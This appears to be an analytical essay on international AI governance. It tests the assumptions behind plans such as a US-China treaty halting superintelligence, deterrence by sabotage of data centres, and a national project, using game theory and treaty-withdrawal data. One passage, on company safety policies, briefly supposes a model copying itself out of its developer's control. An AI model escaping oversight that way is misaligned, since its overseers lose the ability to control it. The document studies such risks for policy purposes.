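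Scher and colleagues set out to explain the "key assumptions and beliefs" that distinguish their plan from others by answering objections. One objection is that the governments would not agree to it. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025, but believe that leaders would act if they understood the danger. They assume this understanding without giving a reason to expect it. In its later summary, MIRI adds that many policies lack political support "right up until" they suddenly have it, and suggests that a near miss or a popular movement might bring the change. Either could happen, but the examples do not show how likely they are.

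Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China made a pact that bound no one else, it might take other countries a couple of years to catch up. Their plan therefore needs nearly every other country to join or to lack the means to compete. They expect the two powers to achieve this by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing sanctions where those offers fail.

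The answer on research shows how one assumption can lead to another. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. To keep the same level of control, inspectors would have to lower the limit of 16 chips at the same rate. The limit would fall below two chips after two years and to about a fifth of a chip after four. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so by then the limit would cover some home computers. The treaty therefore restricts research that reduces the computing needed for training. This adds the assumption that the people able to do such research, probably thousands or tens of thousands, either stop or get caught.

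Some of the assumptions can become false over time. Scher and colleagues thought that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist in 2025, and that the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. They warned that better methods or more widespread chips could undermine the plan. Anyone who uses their list later needs to recheck these assumptions.

They also name covert state projects and countries outside the treaty as the main threats, and say it is hard to predict how well their safeguards would work. They cite precedents from earlier agreements for each article of the treaty, but caution that a precedent shows governments can adopt a measure, not that it will be effective.

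The procedure still turns up assumptions that get less attention in the roadmap. A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and cooperate during that time while the others make sure it keeps no capacity to pursue superintelligence. A government would probably leave because it had decided to build advanced AI or because it believed a rival was cheating. Either way, it would have a strong reason to expel the inspectors on the first day.

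Another assumption concerns inspections. According to MIRI's summary, the Executive Council approves short-notice "challenge" inspections and acts by unanimous consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own facilities. In that case, the treaty depends on each country admitting inspectors when it has something to hide, or on the other's spies finding out anyway. The treaty provides for the second possibility by committing both countries to do their own intelligence work.

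### What competitive plans need from rivals

A treaty obviously depends on cooperation. Plans to win a race or to frighten a rival into restraint also need other parties to behave in particular ways, though this may be less obvious.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four routes. In a coordinated halt, which they favour and which the draft treaty would put into practice, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development and eventually use them. In a US national project, the American government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. Light-touch regulation leaves development to private companies, much as in 2025. Under mutual threats of sabotage, countries hold back because each expects its rivals to attack any project that gets too far ahead. Barnett and Scher connect the routes in a diagram and state that it assumes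 the world avoids catastrophe at each step, which makes it an example of backward planning that openly leaves out the failures.

The national project has to keep its lead, keep its AI from terrorists, and avoid war and a seizure of power at home. These conditions become assumptions about cooperation when we name the actors involved. China must not steal the model or sabotage the project while the United States approaches permanent dominance. American companies must bring their staff, chips and models into a government programme. The officials who end up controlling the AI must leave elections and courts in place.

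Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think the assumption about China is implausible. Satellites could easily spot a huge compound in the American desert, and an attack could disable it. The three expect China to act before the project succeeds, because an American superintelligence would endanger China whether or not the Americans controlled it.

Their alternative, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, turns this threat into a form of deterrence. It is named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which neither side dared to launch its nuclear weapons first. Under it, a state does not try to dominate through AI because it expects its rivals to corrupt its training runs, cut the cooling or power to its data centres or, in the extreme, bomb them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this arrangement already exists by default and that states need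 only a shared recognition of their situation, not lengthy treaty negotiations.

But Hendrycks and colleagues also list what would keep the arrangement stable, and much of it requires cooperation. Each side must know that the other is ready to attack, and both must have the same understanding of the steps from spying to open war. They must be able to tell an attempt to build superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service, which Hendrycks and colleagues hope inspections will make possible. Both sides should build data centres far from cities and reach formal understandings not to fortify them. They must also keep large stocks of chips away from extremists, whom the threat of attack might not deter.

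A shared understanding of the red line may be the hardest of these to achieve. A missile launch is a distinct event, but an AI project approaches superintelligence gradually, and experts disagree about how close any particular project is. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide many cyberattacks. This helps the attacker, but it also means an ordinary hardware fault could look like sabotage.

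Another difficulty Barnett and Scher identify is that security at the leading AI projects has to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the work. Neither government controls that balance alone, and a company that improves its defences for commercial reasons could upset it.

The draft treaty and the deterrence proposal come from opposing camps, but both would permit attacks on data centres, and both work only if the conflict stops there. Under the treaty, attackers are supposed to limit the damage, explain their actions publicly and stop once the forbidden work has ended. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on both sides understanding the steps of escalation in advance. Either approach might help, but neither gives a nuclear-armed country a reason to accept the loss of its most valuable computers. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war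 as low under a halt and high under threats of sabotage, which makes sense only if a halt rarely has to be enforced with weapons.

Hendrycks and colleagues also criticise a voluntary moratorium. They write that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged", and that without verification (checks that show each party whether the others are complying), every side would continue in secret. The draft treaty, which appeared later in 2025, has provisions for both force and verification. How well it answers the objection depends on whether the checks would work.

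### Light-touch regulation and the companies' own promises

Under the light-touch route, safety depends largely on what companies choose to do. The leading developers publish safety policies that state which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) examines such policies, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the main examples, and compares them with arrangements for nuclear accidents, pandemics and critical infrastructure. Its argument is qualitative and does not include a systematic count of clauses.

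Mengesha found that the policies have clear internal triggers. When a model reaches a stated level of ability, a named body inside the company must require more safeguards or withhold the model. But each trigger concerns one company and one type of hazard. The policies have no explicit response to a cyberattack that also disables a biology laboratory's safety systems, or to a model that copies itself out of a company's control but then fails to improve itself further.

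Mengesha concludes from this that the policies implicitly assume that prevention will work and that, if it fails, everyone else will know what to do. The second is a cooperation assumption with no named actor. Rewritten to name the actors, it might read, "Within hours of an escape, rival developers, cloud companies and the government share what they know and agree who shuts down what." According to Mengesha, these actors lack a common vocabulary for such an event, an agreed way to escalate it and knowledge of each other's plans. Mengesha proposes a public register in which they would file those plans in advance.

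Anthropic's proposals, as Mengesha describes them, include a clause that allows the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes the same capability threshold without them. Because the clause is explicit, readers can see that Anthropic's commitment depends on its competitors using those safeguards too.

### The assumptions side by side

The table applies the procedure to the plans above and lists only load-bearing assumptions. The rows on deterrence cover both the fourth route and the more detailed proposal from Hendrycks and colleagues. Every assumption listed is also vulnerable, and the last column gives a plausible event that could make it fail.

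| Plan | Who must do what, and for how long | What they give up | Who would notice a failure | Argued or stipulated | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated halt | The US and China stop frontier AI development until it is safe to resume, perhaps for decades | Economic and military gains from better AI | Everyone, if one leaves openly | Partly argued | A new leader doubts the danger |
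| Draft treaty | Every member puts its large chip clusters under monitoring while the treaty lasts | Secrecy and a reserve of computing power | Inspectors, whistleblowers and rival spies | Argued | An army keeps one cluster off the register |
| Draft treaty | A departing member helps the others remove its capacity for 12 months | The freedom it is leaving to regain | The other members, almost at once | Stipulated | It expels the inspectors when it gives notice |
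| US national project | China does not steal the model or sabotage the project before the US lead is decisive | Protection against a dominant rival | American security services, perhaps too late | Stipulated | An insider copies the model |
| US national project | American companies bring their staff, chips and models into the project until it ends | Profit and independence | The US government | Stipulated | A large company goes to court |
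| US national project | Officials who control the AI leave elections and courts in place permanently | A chance to keep power | Courts, legislators and the press, if they can still act | Stipulated | A president uses the AI against opponents |
| Light-touch regulation | Competing companies hold back dangerous models for as long as no law compels them | Revenue and market share | Often only the company's own staff | Stipulated | One company releases its model and the rest follow |
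| Deterrence by sabotage | The US and China agree which projects cross the line throughout the standoff | Freedom to run large projects without explanation | Perhaps nobody until an attack | Partly argued | One side mistakes a commercial project for a bid for dominance |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Both leave their data centres open to spying and attack throughout the standoff | Protection for their most valuable computers | Spies and satellite analysts | Argued | New methods spread training over many small sites |
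| Deterrence by sabotage; draft treaty | A country that loses a data centre to an attack does not widen the conflict | Retaliation | Everyone | Partly argued | The attack kills civilians |

The treaty and the deterrence proposal do better in the fifth column than the national project and light-touch regulation, but the comparison is not entirely fair because advocates wrote the first two and critics described the others. Barnett and Scher based the national project on stories by the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner and by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and they say they may have misrepresented other people's positions. Before rejecting the national project for its unsupported assumptions, a reader should check its supporters' own arguments.

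A long list of assumptions is not a sign of a bad plan. The draft treaty sets out thresholds, deadlines and named bodies in fifteen articles, so a reader can find many things to question. A two-page strategy may depend on just as many conditions, even if they are unstated.

### Multiplying the chances

Suppose a plan needs five independent conditions, each with an 80 percent chance of holding. Independent means that learning whether one holds doesn't change the chances of the others. Multiplying the chances, as with the six milestones earlier, gives about a 33 percent chance that all five hold. This figure is useful as a warning, but it can be badly wrong as an estimate for an actual roadmap.

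Cooperation assumptions are rarely independent. If relations between Washington and Beijing are good, both are more likely to sign a treaty, admit inspectors and keep paying for them. Suppose relations are equally likely to be good or bad, and each condition has a 95 percent chance of holding if they are good and a 65 percent chance if they are bad. Each condition still has an 80 percent chance overall, but the chance that all five hold is now about 44 percent, the average of 77 percent when relations are good and 12 percent when they are bad. If the conditions always held or failed together, the chance that all five hold would be 80 percent.

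Conditions can also work against each other, and then the chance may be lower than 33 percent. Stricter inspections make cheating harder but may discourage a government from signing. Better security at data centres keeps terrorists out but also makes it harder for rivals to see what is going on inside. At the extreme, if exactly one of the five conditions failed every time, and each was equally likely to be the one that failed, each would still have an 80 percent chance of holding, but the plan would never succeed.

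A planner can deal with much of this by estimating the conditions in order. For the third condition, the planner estimates how likely it is to hold *given that* the first two have held. Multiplying these estimates gives the chance that all the conditions hold, whether or not they are connected. The result still depends on how finely the planner divides the list. Splitting one condition into two should leave their combined chance unchanged, but a planner who gives every item 80 percent will become more pessimistic each time they split one.

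Simply multiplying the probabilities also leaves out backups. If the technical body's inspectors miss a hidden cluster, for example, the other side's intelligence service may find it. If each of the five conditions has a backup that works half the time when the condition fails, each need has a 90 percent chance of being met, and all five are met about 59 percent of the time. By comparison, adding a wholly separate second plan with the same 33 percent chance of success as the first would give about a 55 percent chance that at least one succeeds.

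Real alternatives are seldom so separate. Barnett and Scher hope that a standoff based on sabotage could develop into an agreed halt, and governments whose treaty collapsed might go back to threatening each other's data centres. But both routes depend on frontier AI needing many chips in places that outsiders can find. If somebody discovers how to train dangerous models on a few ordinary computers, neither inspectors nor saboteurs will know where to look.

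## Who would defect, and when it would pay

Each party's decision to cooperate as a plan assumes, or to defect, depends on what it could gain by defecting, what it would risk, and what it expects the others to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, offers simple ways to analyze this decision.

### Six cases to write down

A safeguard against one kind of defection may do nothing about another, so anyone testing a roadmap should list at least these six cases and ask who might be tempted by each.

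| Case | Kind of assumption it breaks | Example under a limit on AI training |
|---|---|---|
| A state refuses to join | Coordination | A country with its own chip industry stays out so that it can build advanced AI |
| An outsider free rides | Coordination | A country with no AI project enjoys the added safety but won't pay for inspections |
| A member cheats in secret | Compliance | An army trains a model in an unregistered data centre |
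| A company breaks the rules of a state that has signed | Compliance | A developer splits one large training run into several that fall below the limit |
| A member withdraws openly | Stable institutions | A new president gives notice and restarts training |
| Members loosen the rules gradually | Stable institutions | Governments add exemptions until the limit covers very little |

A state that refuses to join usually wants to do what the treaty forbids. A free rider may welcome the treaty but want others to carry the burden, so a modest payment might bring it in. Barrett (1994) emphasises in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that no third party can enforce a treaty between states. Governments therefore have few ways to prevent refusal or free riding, or to stop a member from leaving.

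A company may break the rules even when its government sincerely wants them followed. Threatening that government with sanctions achieves little if it has too few inspectors to find the offender.

Gradual loosening is easy to miss because no single decision looks like a breach. It can happen even when a treaty's text stays the same, because better training methods let the 16 chips that MIRI's draft treaty leaves unmonitored do more each year.

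### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) analyses a simple game in which two countries compete for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either to develop AI at a normal pace ("restrain") or to go faster and neglect safety ("race").

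Suppose reaching AGI first is worth 100 and reaching it second is worth 20. If both countries make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one races, its chance rises to 75 percent. Racing by either country also creates a danger that lowers each country's expected payoff by 10. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first.

| Danger costs each country 10 | B restrains | B races |
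|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| A races | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A gets 70 by racing and 60 by holding back. If B races, A gets 50 by racing and 30 by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, and the same is true for B. They therefore both race and get 50 each, although they would each get 60 if both held back.

Now suppose the danger costs each country 30.

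| Danger costs each country 30 | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| A races | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

A now does better by restraining if B restrains, but still does better by racing if B races. This is an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma, a coordination game or a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, and each country will restrain if it is confident enough that the other will.

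With these numbers, "confident enough" means seeing a more than two-thirds chance that the other country restrains. Compared with racing, restraining gains a country 10 if its rival also restrains and loses it 20 if its rival races. If the loss from the danger were 100 instead of 30, a 20 percent chance would be enough.

Under Abraham and colleagues' general rule, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the product of two numbers is greater than the loss from the danger. The first number is the increase in a country's chance of winning when it alone races, and the second is the difference in value between coming first and second. Here the product is 0.25 × 80 = 20, so the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the loss passes 20.

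The two games require different plans. In an assurance game, inspections may be enough, because each government wants to hold back once it can see the other doing so. In a prisoner's dilemma, each government is still tempted to defect even when it sees the other holding back, so the plan also needs penalties or rewards that change the payoffs. If a planner mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for an assurance game, the treaty may fail even with excellent inspections. The opposite mistake can also do harm, because heavy threats may convince a willing partner that its rival is preparing to race.

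### The argument that superintelligence is a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to superintelligence is an assurance game. They start from two premises that they attribute to people who want the United States to race. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent. The other is that governments understand this and act rationally, putting their own survival first. Without defending these premises, they argue that anyone who accepts them should also expect a race to be disastrous, for three reasons.

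The first risk is war. A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent might attack the rival project before it was finished, as Hendrycks and colleagues also expect. A racing state could avoid much of this risk only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought they could win. The first case contradicts the premise, and secrecy is unlikely for a project that needs enormous data centres. If rivals thought they could win, the race would be close, with no time to spare for safety.

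The second reason is loss of control. An AI that could defeat every army would also endanger the state that built it. And it would probably have to improve extremely fast to give a decisive advantage, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. The third reason is that whoever controlled the AI could seize power at home, so the United States might lose its democracy even if it won the race.

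Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer mutual restraint to a race and would race only if it expected the other to. In one of their examples, Washington thinks building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with survival would build. If inspections lowered its estimate of the Chinese risk to 5 percent, it would hold back.

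This is why they think verification can be far from perfect. Their payoff table gives each state 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for a mutual race. A state that races alone should get 2 and its restrained rival 0. The printed table swaps these two values, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. With the corrected payoffs, a state should restrain itself if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will do the same.

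### The case against it

The 11 percent figure depends on the table's assumption that a state loses just 1 by being the only one to hold back. If the lone restrained state got −50 instead of 0, it would need to be 86 percent sure that its rival would also hold back for restraint to be the better choice. A decisive military advantage might well make the loss that large. The commentator Hunter Ash argues that a nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, while a country that has refrained from building superintelligence has nothing to retaliate with.

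The argument also holds only if each government prefers mutual restraint to building alone. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 forum post that quotes Ash and disagrees, calculates when restraint is better. Suppose nothing changes if neither side builds, while a state that builds alone either wins safely or causes a disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, building alone is worse than mutual restraint once the chance of disaster exceeds 10 percent. If disaster is only as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 percent.

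Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they write as though any non-negligible danger would make both governments prefer restraint. A government that put the total danger at 2 percent, and considered disaster nine times as bad as victory is good, would still want to build. Surveys of AI researchers cannot settle whether the governments would prefer restraint, because that depends on what the leaders in Washington and Beijing believe.

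Governments may also care more about their relative position than about distant risks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. In this model, a state that slows down for safety loses security if its rival carries on, which creates a prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma arises largely because the security formula leaves out disaster, on the grounds that military defeat is an immediate threat and loss of control a later one. Some leaders probably do think this way, particularly those who expect to leave office before the later threat arrives.

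The political scientist James Fearon also disputes the premise of a decisive advantage. He argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AGI would not make it safe to attack a nuclear power, because nobody could test a disarming first strike in advance and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons unpredictably. If Fearon is right, governments have less reason to race but also less reason to fear each other's projects, so the result could be either game. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that a government might attack merely because it believed a rival was close to such a capability.

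Verification is another point of disagreement. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses look alike and are spread throughout the economy, so inspectors would have to see many secrets to learn whether a state was complying. Katzke and Futerman, drawing on earlier research by the same two scholars, accept this for AI in general. They expect a superintelligence project to be easier to recognise because it would need the very largest data centres, though they concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make this harder.

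### What the race models find

Formal models can show which assumptions produce each game. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early example, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if it doesn't, there is a disaster.

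A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on its "enmity". An enmity of 0 means the team does not care who wins, and an enmity of 1 means it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The table applies their formulas to the case where capabilities lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capabilities | Chance of disaster if every team knows all capabilities |
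|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More rivals and greater hostility raise the risk. Teams' knowledge of each other's progress also raises it, because a leading team that knows a competitor is close cuts safety to stay ahead. Inspections that reveal who is winning could therefore do harm if the treaty later collapsed. It would be safer for inspectors to report only whether each side was complying.

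The teams in this model cannot agree to stop, and a disaster can never be worse for them than a rival's victory is at the highest enmity. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, remove the second restriction and let two states choose between a pause and a race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They find four possible "worlds":

- In *Preemption*, both race.
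- In *Trust*, each pauses if it expects the other to. This is the assurance game.
- In *Safe Harmony*, both pause whatever the other does.
- In *Subversion*, the leader pauses and the state behind it races to catch up.

Suppose the states are evenly matched and the winner takes everything. At the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty charted in the paper, its formulas give Preemption when catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, Trust when the ratio is between about 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony when it is higher. At the higher level, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2 because racing gives a less reliable advantage.

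Subversion appears when the states are unequal. If the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice, and catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, only the leader pauses. Inspections would not fix this, because the laggard wants to race even when it knows the leader has paused. Planners therefore need to consider each party's payoffs separately.

The model's assumptions favor a moratorium more than they first appear to. A state that pauses can still win, with no risk of catastrophe, so "pause" means something closer to slow and perfectly safe development than to a ban. Roussel and colleagues also treat each state as a single actor, though they acknowledge that an American president who faces an election every four years may choose differently from a country planning for its long-term interest.

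In the game economists call Deadlock, neither side wants an agreement, because both prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race in which, if there is no risk of disaster, two players who always develop unsafely get 68 each, while two who always develop safely get 59. Once the risk of losing everything passes about 13 percent, the unsafe pair do worse than the safe pair, and both players can gain from cooperating. Governments that put the risk lower than that would see no reason to begin talks.

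### How large a treaty can enforce itself

When a treaty has many possible members, free riding by outsiders becomes important. Economists who study environmental treaties call an agreement stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) reports that the founding studies of the early 1990s, including Barrett's, typically found stable treaties of only two or three countries unless states had an extra incentive to join.

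Suppose, for example, that there are twenty states, and each one that takes part gives up 10 units and provides a benefit of 3 units to every state, including itself. With *k* participants, each participant gets 3*k* − 10 and each outsider gets 3*k*. If all twenty take part, each gets 60 − 10 = 50.

No state would take part alone, since it would give up 10 to gain 3. But suppose the members of a treaty decide together and act only when acting benefits them. Three members would each get 9 − 10 = −1, so they would do nothing, while four would each get 12 − 10 = 2, so they would go ahead. None of the four would leave, because the other three would then stop acting and the state that left would get 0 instead of 2.

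A fifth state would get 15 − 10 = 5 by joining, but it gets 12 from the other four's efforts if it stays out, so it and the remaining fifteen stay out. The treaty stays at four members, who get 2 each, while the sixteen outsiders get 12 each. The total is 200, compared with 1,000 under full cooperation.

Changing the benefit that each participant provides gives a discouraging pattern.

| Benefit to each state per participant | Members of the stable treaty | Payoff to each state if all 20 take part | Share of the possible total achieved |
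|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 17 | 2 | 85% |
| 3 | 4 | 50 | 20% |
| 9 | 2 | 170 | 10% |

When cooperation is worth a lot, a few states will go ahead without the rest, and the rest can rely on them. More generally, treaties attract many members mainly when there is little to gain, which Barrett called the paradox of cooperation. Finus, Furini and Rohrer later proved this in full for the 1994 model in *Barrett's paradox of cooperation*.

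In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), Barrett found that three countries can be too many to sustain full cooperation on some problems, while 200 can be few enough on others. When countries deal with each other repeatedly, they can sustain larger treaties by threatening to abandon cooperation if a member defects. But carrying out that threat would hurt them too, so it may not be believable. Trade penalties and rules that delay a treaty until enough states have joined can also change whether defection pays.

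A ban on superintelligence differs from the linear example because one state with enough chips could defeat the ban's purpose, whereas each extra participant in a climate treaty reduces emissions a little. If everyone knows that the ban will collapse without a particular state, that state cannot free ride on it, and its choice looks more like the two-player games above. The linear example fits better for costs that the members share, such as paying for inspectors or refusing profitable chip sales.

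### When secret cheating pays

Suppose a government would gain *G* by cheating undetected and lose *L* if caught, both relative to complying. If *q* is the chance of detection, its expected gain from cheating is (1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*. Cheating is therefore better on average than complying when *q* is less than *G*/(*G* + *L*).

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 30, the threshold is 10/40, or 25 percent. Inspectors who catch three cheats in ten would deter a government that calculates this way. If the loss is only 5, the threshold rises to 10/15, or 67 percent. A plan with good inspectors can therefore still fail if its penalties are weak.

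The loss deters cheating only if the government expects to suffer it. If the government thinks the other members would impose the loss of 30 only half the time, the expected loss is 15 and the threshold rises to 40 percent. Members may hesitate because sanctions hurt their own exporters or because the evidence comes from a spy they do not want to expose.

Whether defection is worthwhile also depends on how long the hidden project takes. If inspectors have a 10 percent chance of finding it each year, they have a 27 percent chance over three years, which is just enough to deter when the threshold is 25 percent. But a two-year project faces only a 19 percent chance, so it would be worthwhile. The annual chance depends partly on how much compute a government could hide.

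Companies can make the same calculation. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models developers who skip safety precautions and face a set chance of exposure. If they are exposed, nobody adopts their products and they earn nothing. For a company that earns 20 by complying and 30 by cutting corners, *G* is 10 and *L* is 20, so the threshold is 33 percent. Even a high chance of exposure may not deter a company close to bankruptcy, because it has little to lose.

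### A prize that ends the game

If the prize is a decisive and permanent advantage, cheating is much harder to deter. With a gain of 1,000 and a loss of 30, cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of detection is above 97 percent. Bringing that threshold back to 25 percent would require a loss of 3,000, and few penalties short of a major war are likely to be that large.

A state that defects may also escape punishment if it finishes superintelligence before the others act, so detection matters only if it comes in time to stop the project. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of victory.

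Abraham and colleagues examine the same problem in a repeated version of their game. Players in a repeated game may cooperate because a rival can punish them in the next round. But AGI ends this game, so a country that cheats near the end may never face another round. If each round has a 90 percent chance of passing without AGI, the countries can expect nine such rounds on average, compared with one if the chance is 50 percent. A treaty that relies on future punishment therefore weakens as its members come to think AGI is near.

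The danger of losing control, by contrast, discourages cheating, since a cheat would run that risk too. Suppose a safe victory is worth 1,000 and a disaster is worth −9,000. A government that puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent expects to gain 900 and lose 900, so it has no reason to cheat even if nobody is watching. A government that puts it at 1 percent expects a net gain of 900, and with a penalty of 30 for being caught, it would cheat unless detection was almost certain.

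Two governments that differ only in their confidence about safety can thus have different incentives to defect, and a single government's incentives can change. If its scientists made a real advance in controlling AI, or wrongly believed they had, building in secret would look much safer, and a treaty that had seemed stable might fail. Any plan to halt development "until it is safe" has to account for one party deciding it is safe before the others do.

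### Sharing technology in return for restraint

One way to change the payoffs is to reward the state that is behind for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), models such a deal. In the model, two states accumulate AI knowledge over many rounds, and each discovery brings some benefit. At an unknown point, one discovery produces "transformative AI", which permanently benefits the state that gets it and harms the other. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both.

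Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and the leader no longer has to fear defeat or the laggard's accidents.

Paying the laggard can fail where sharing technology works. If the leader pays cash, it keeps advancing and the gap grows, until the laggard is too far behind to threaten a race and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal or start racing before it falls that far behind. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to re-enter the race. Still, Stafford and Trager find some cases in which only cash works.

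When ordinary AI discoveries are valuable enough, the size of the gap between the leader and the laggard decides whether a deal is possible. In one example, a laggard one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning. If the laggard is three or more behind, the leader has too little to fear and will not share. Both accept a deal only when the gap is two. When ordinary discoveries are worth less, a large gap can be enough to prevent a race, but when they are worth too much, no gap prevents one.

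Technology sharing can survive imperfect verification. Stafford and Trager also model a laggard that can research in secret, which the leader discovers only if an accident happens. The deal still holds for some parameter values, such as when transformative AI is probably many rounds away or accidents are very damaging. The laggard then has little to gain from secret research and would risk losing the free technology.

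Stafford and Trager's historical model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The first American and Soviet draft did not offer this access, and the two governments added it after other countries objected. Stafford and Trager argue that the offer was essential to winning those countries over, although at least one historian disputes that the treaty was a bargain of this kind. They also cite evidence that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons.

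The same problem could be worse with AI. Turning a reactor design into a bomb takes further work, but a better training method for medical AI might be immediately useful in a superintelligence project. The deal also leaves the leader free to build transformative AI, which in the model benefits the leader without adding any risk of losing control. The deal therefore suits a plan in which one country goes first and the others accept it. In a coordinated halt, the leader would have to stop too, and receiving its own technology back would give it no reason to.

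## How often commitments of this kind have held

Models show when a party would gain by defecting, but not how often governments and companies actually defect. Anyone testing a roadmap can look at past commitments to judge how safe its assumptions of compliance and stable institutions are. There are decades of evidence on treaties but only a few years of promises on AI, mostly by companies.

### How often states leave treaties

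Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, made the first systematic count of withdrawals from multilateral treaties (those with more than two parties). Between 1945 and 2004, states ratified such treaties 32,021 times and withdrew 1,547 times. In ten of the twelve five-year periods, withdrawals came to between 0.5 and 1.3 percent of all ratifications registered by the end of the period. That means a state withdrew from a given treaty at a rate of very roughly 0.2 percent a year.

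This low rate is less reassuring for a plan that needs every member to stay. If each of 100 members independently has a 0.2 percent chance of leaving in a given year, the chance that at least one leaves that year is 18 percent. One departure could be enough to undermine a ban on superintelligence if the departing state has many chips.

Helfer's count also excludes treaties between two states, although UN records show many more withdrawals from those. Withdrawal by either state ends a two-party treaty, and a core agreement between the United States and China would be similarly fragile. The count also omits secret breaches and states that never joined.

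Older treaties are also more likely to have lost a member. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties that states concluded since 1945, 3.5 percent had lost a member by the end of 2004, but many of them were recent. Among the 265 treaties from 1945 to 1949, the figure was 14 percent. Helfer suggests that treaties may have a "shelf life", or that states leave those that have become outdated.

*Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a later study of UN records from 1919 to 2019, found more than 4,800 withdrawals. States left security agreements less often than economic, labour and environmental ones, which is mildly encouraging for an AI treaty. But withdrawals peaked during global upheavals such as decolonisation and the end of the Cold War, and the arrival of very powerful AI would probably be another such upheaval.

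Treaty drafters could forbid withdrawal, but Helfer points out that more states join a treaty when they can leave it easily. Easy exit also makes members less willing to spend money on complying, because their partners may soon leave. Arms control treaties usually allow a state to leave only for serious reasons, but let that state judge whether it has them. Under the 1972 treaty on missile defences, for example, either superpower could withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests.

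### What a high compliance rate can hide

By the mid-1990s, a group of scholars had concluded that states generally keep their treaties and that punishment plays little part in this. They blamed most breaches on vague wording, weak administration or economic change, and recommended technical help and openness instead of sanctions. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996) accepted that compliance was high but disputed what it showed.

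They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no more than in a district that kept its rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments are similarly selective about treaties and seldom spend years negotiating one they expect members to break.

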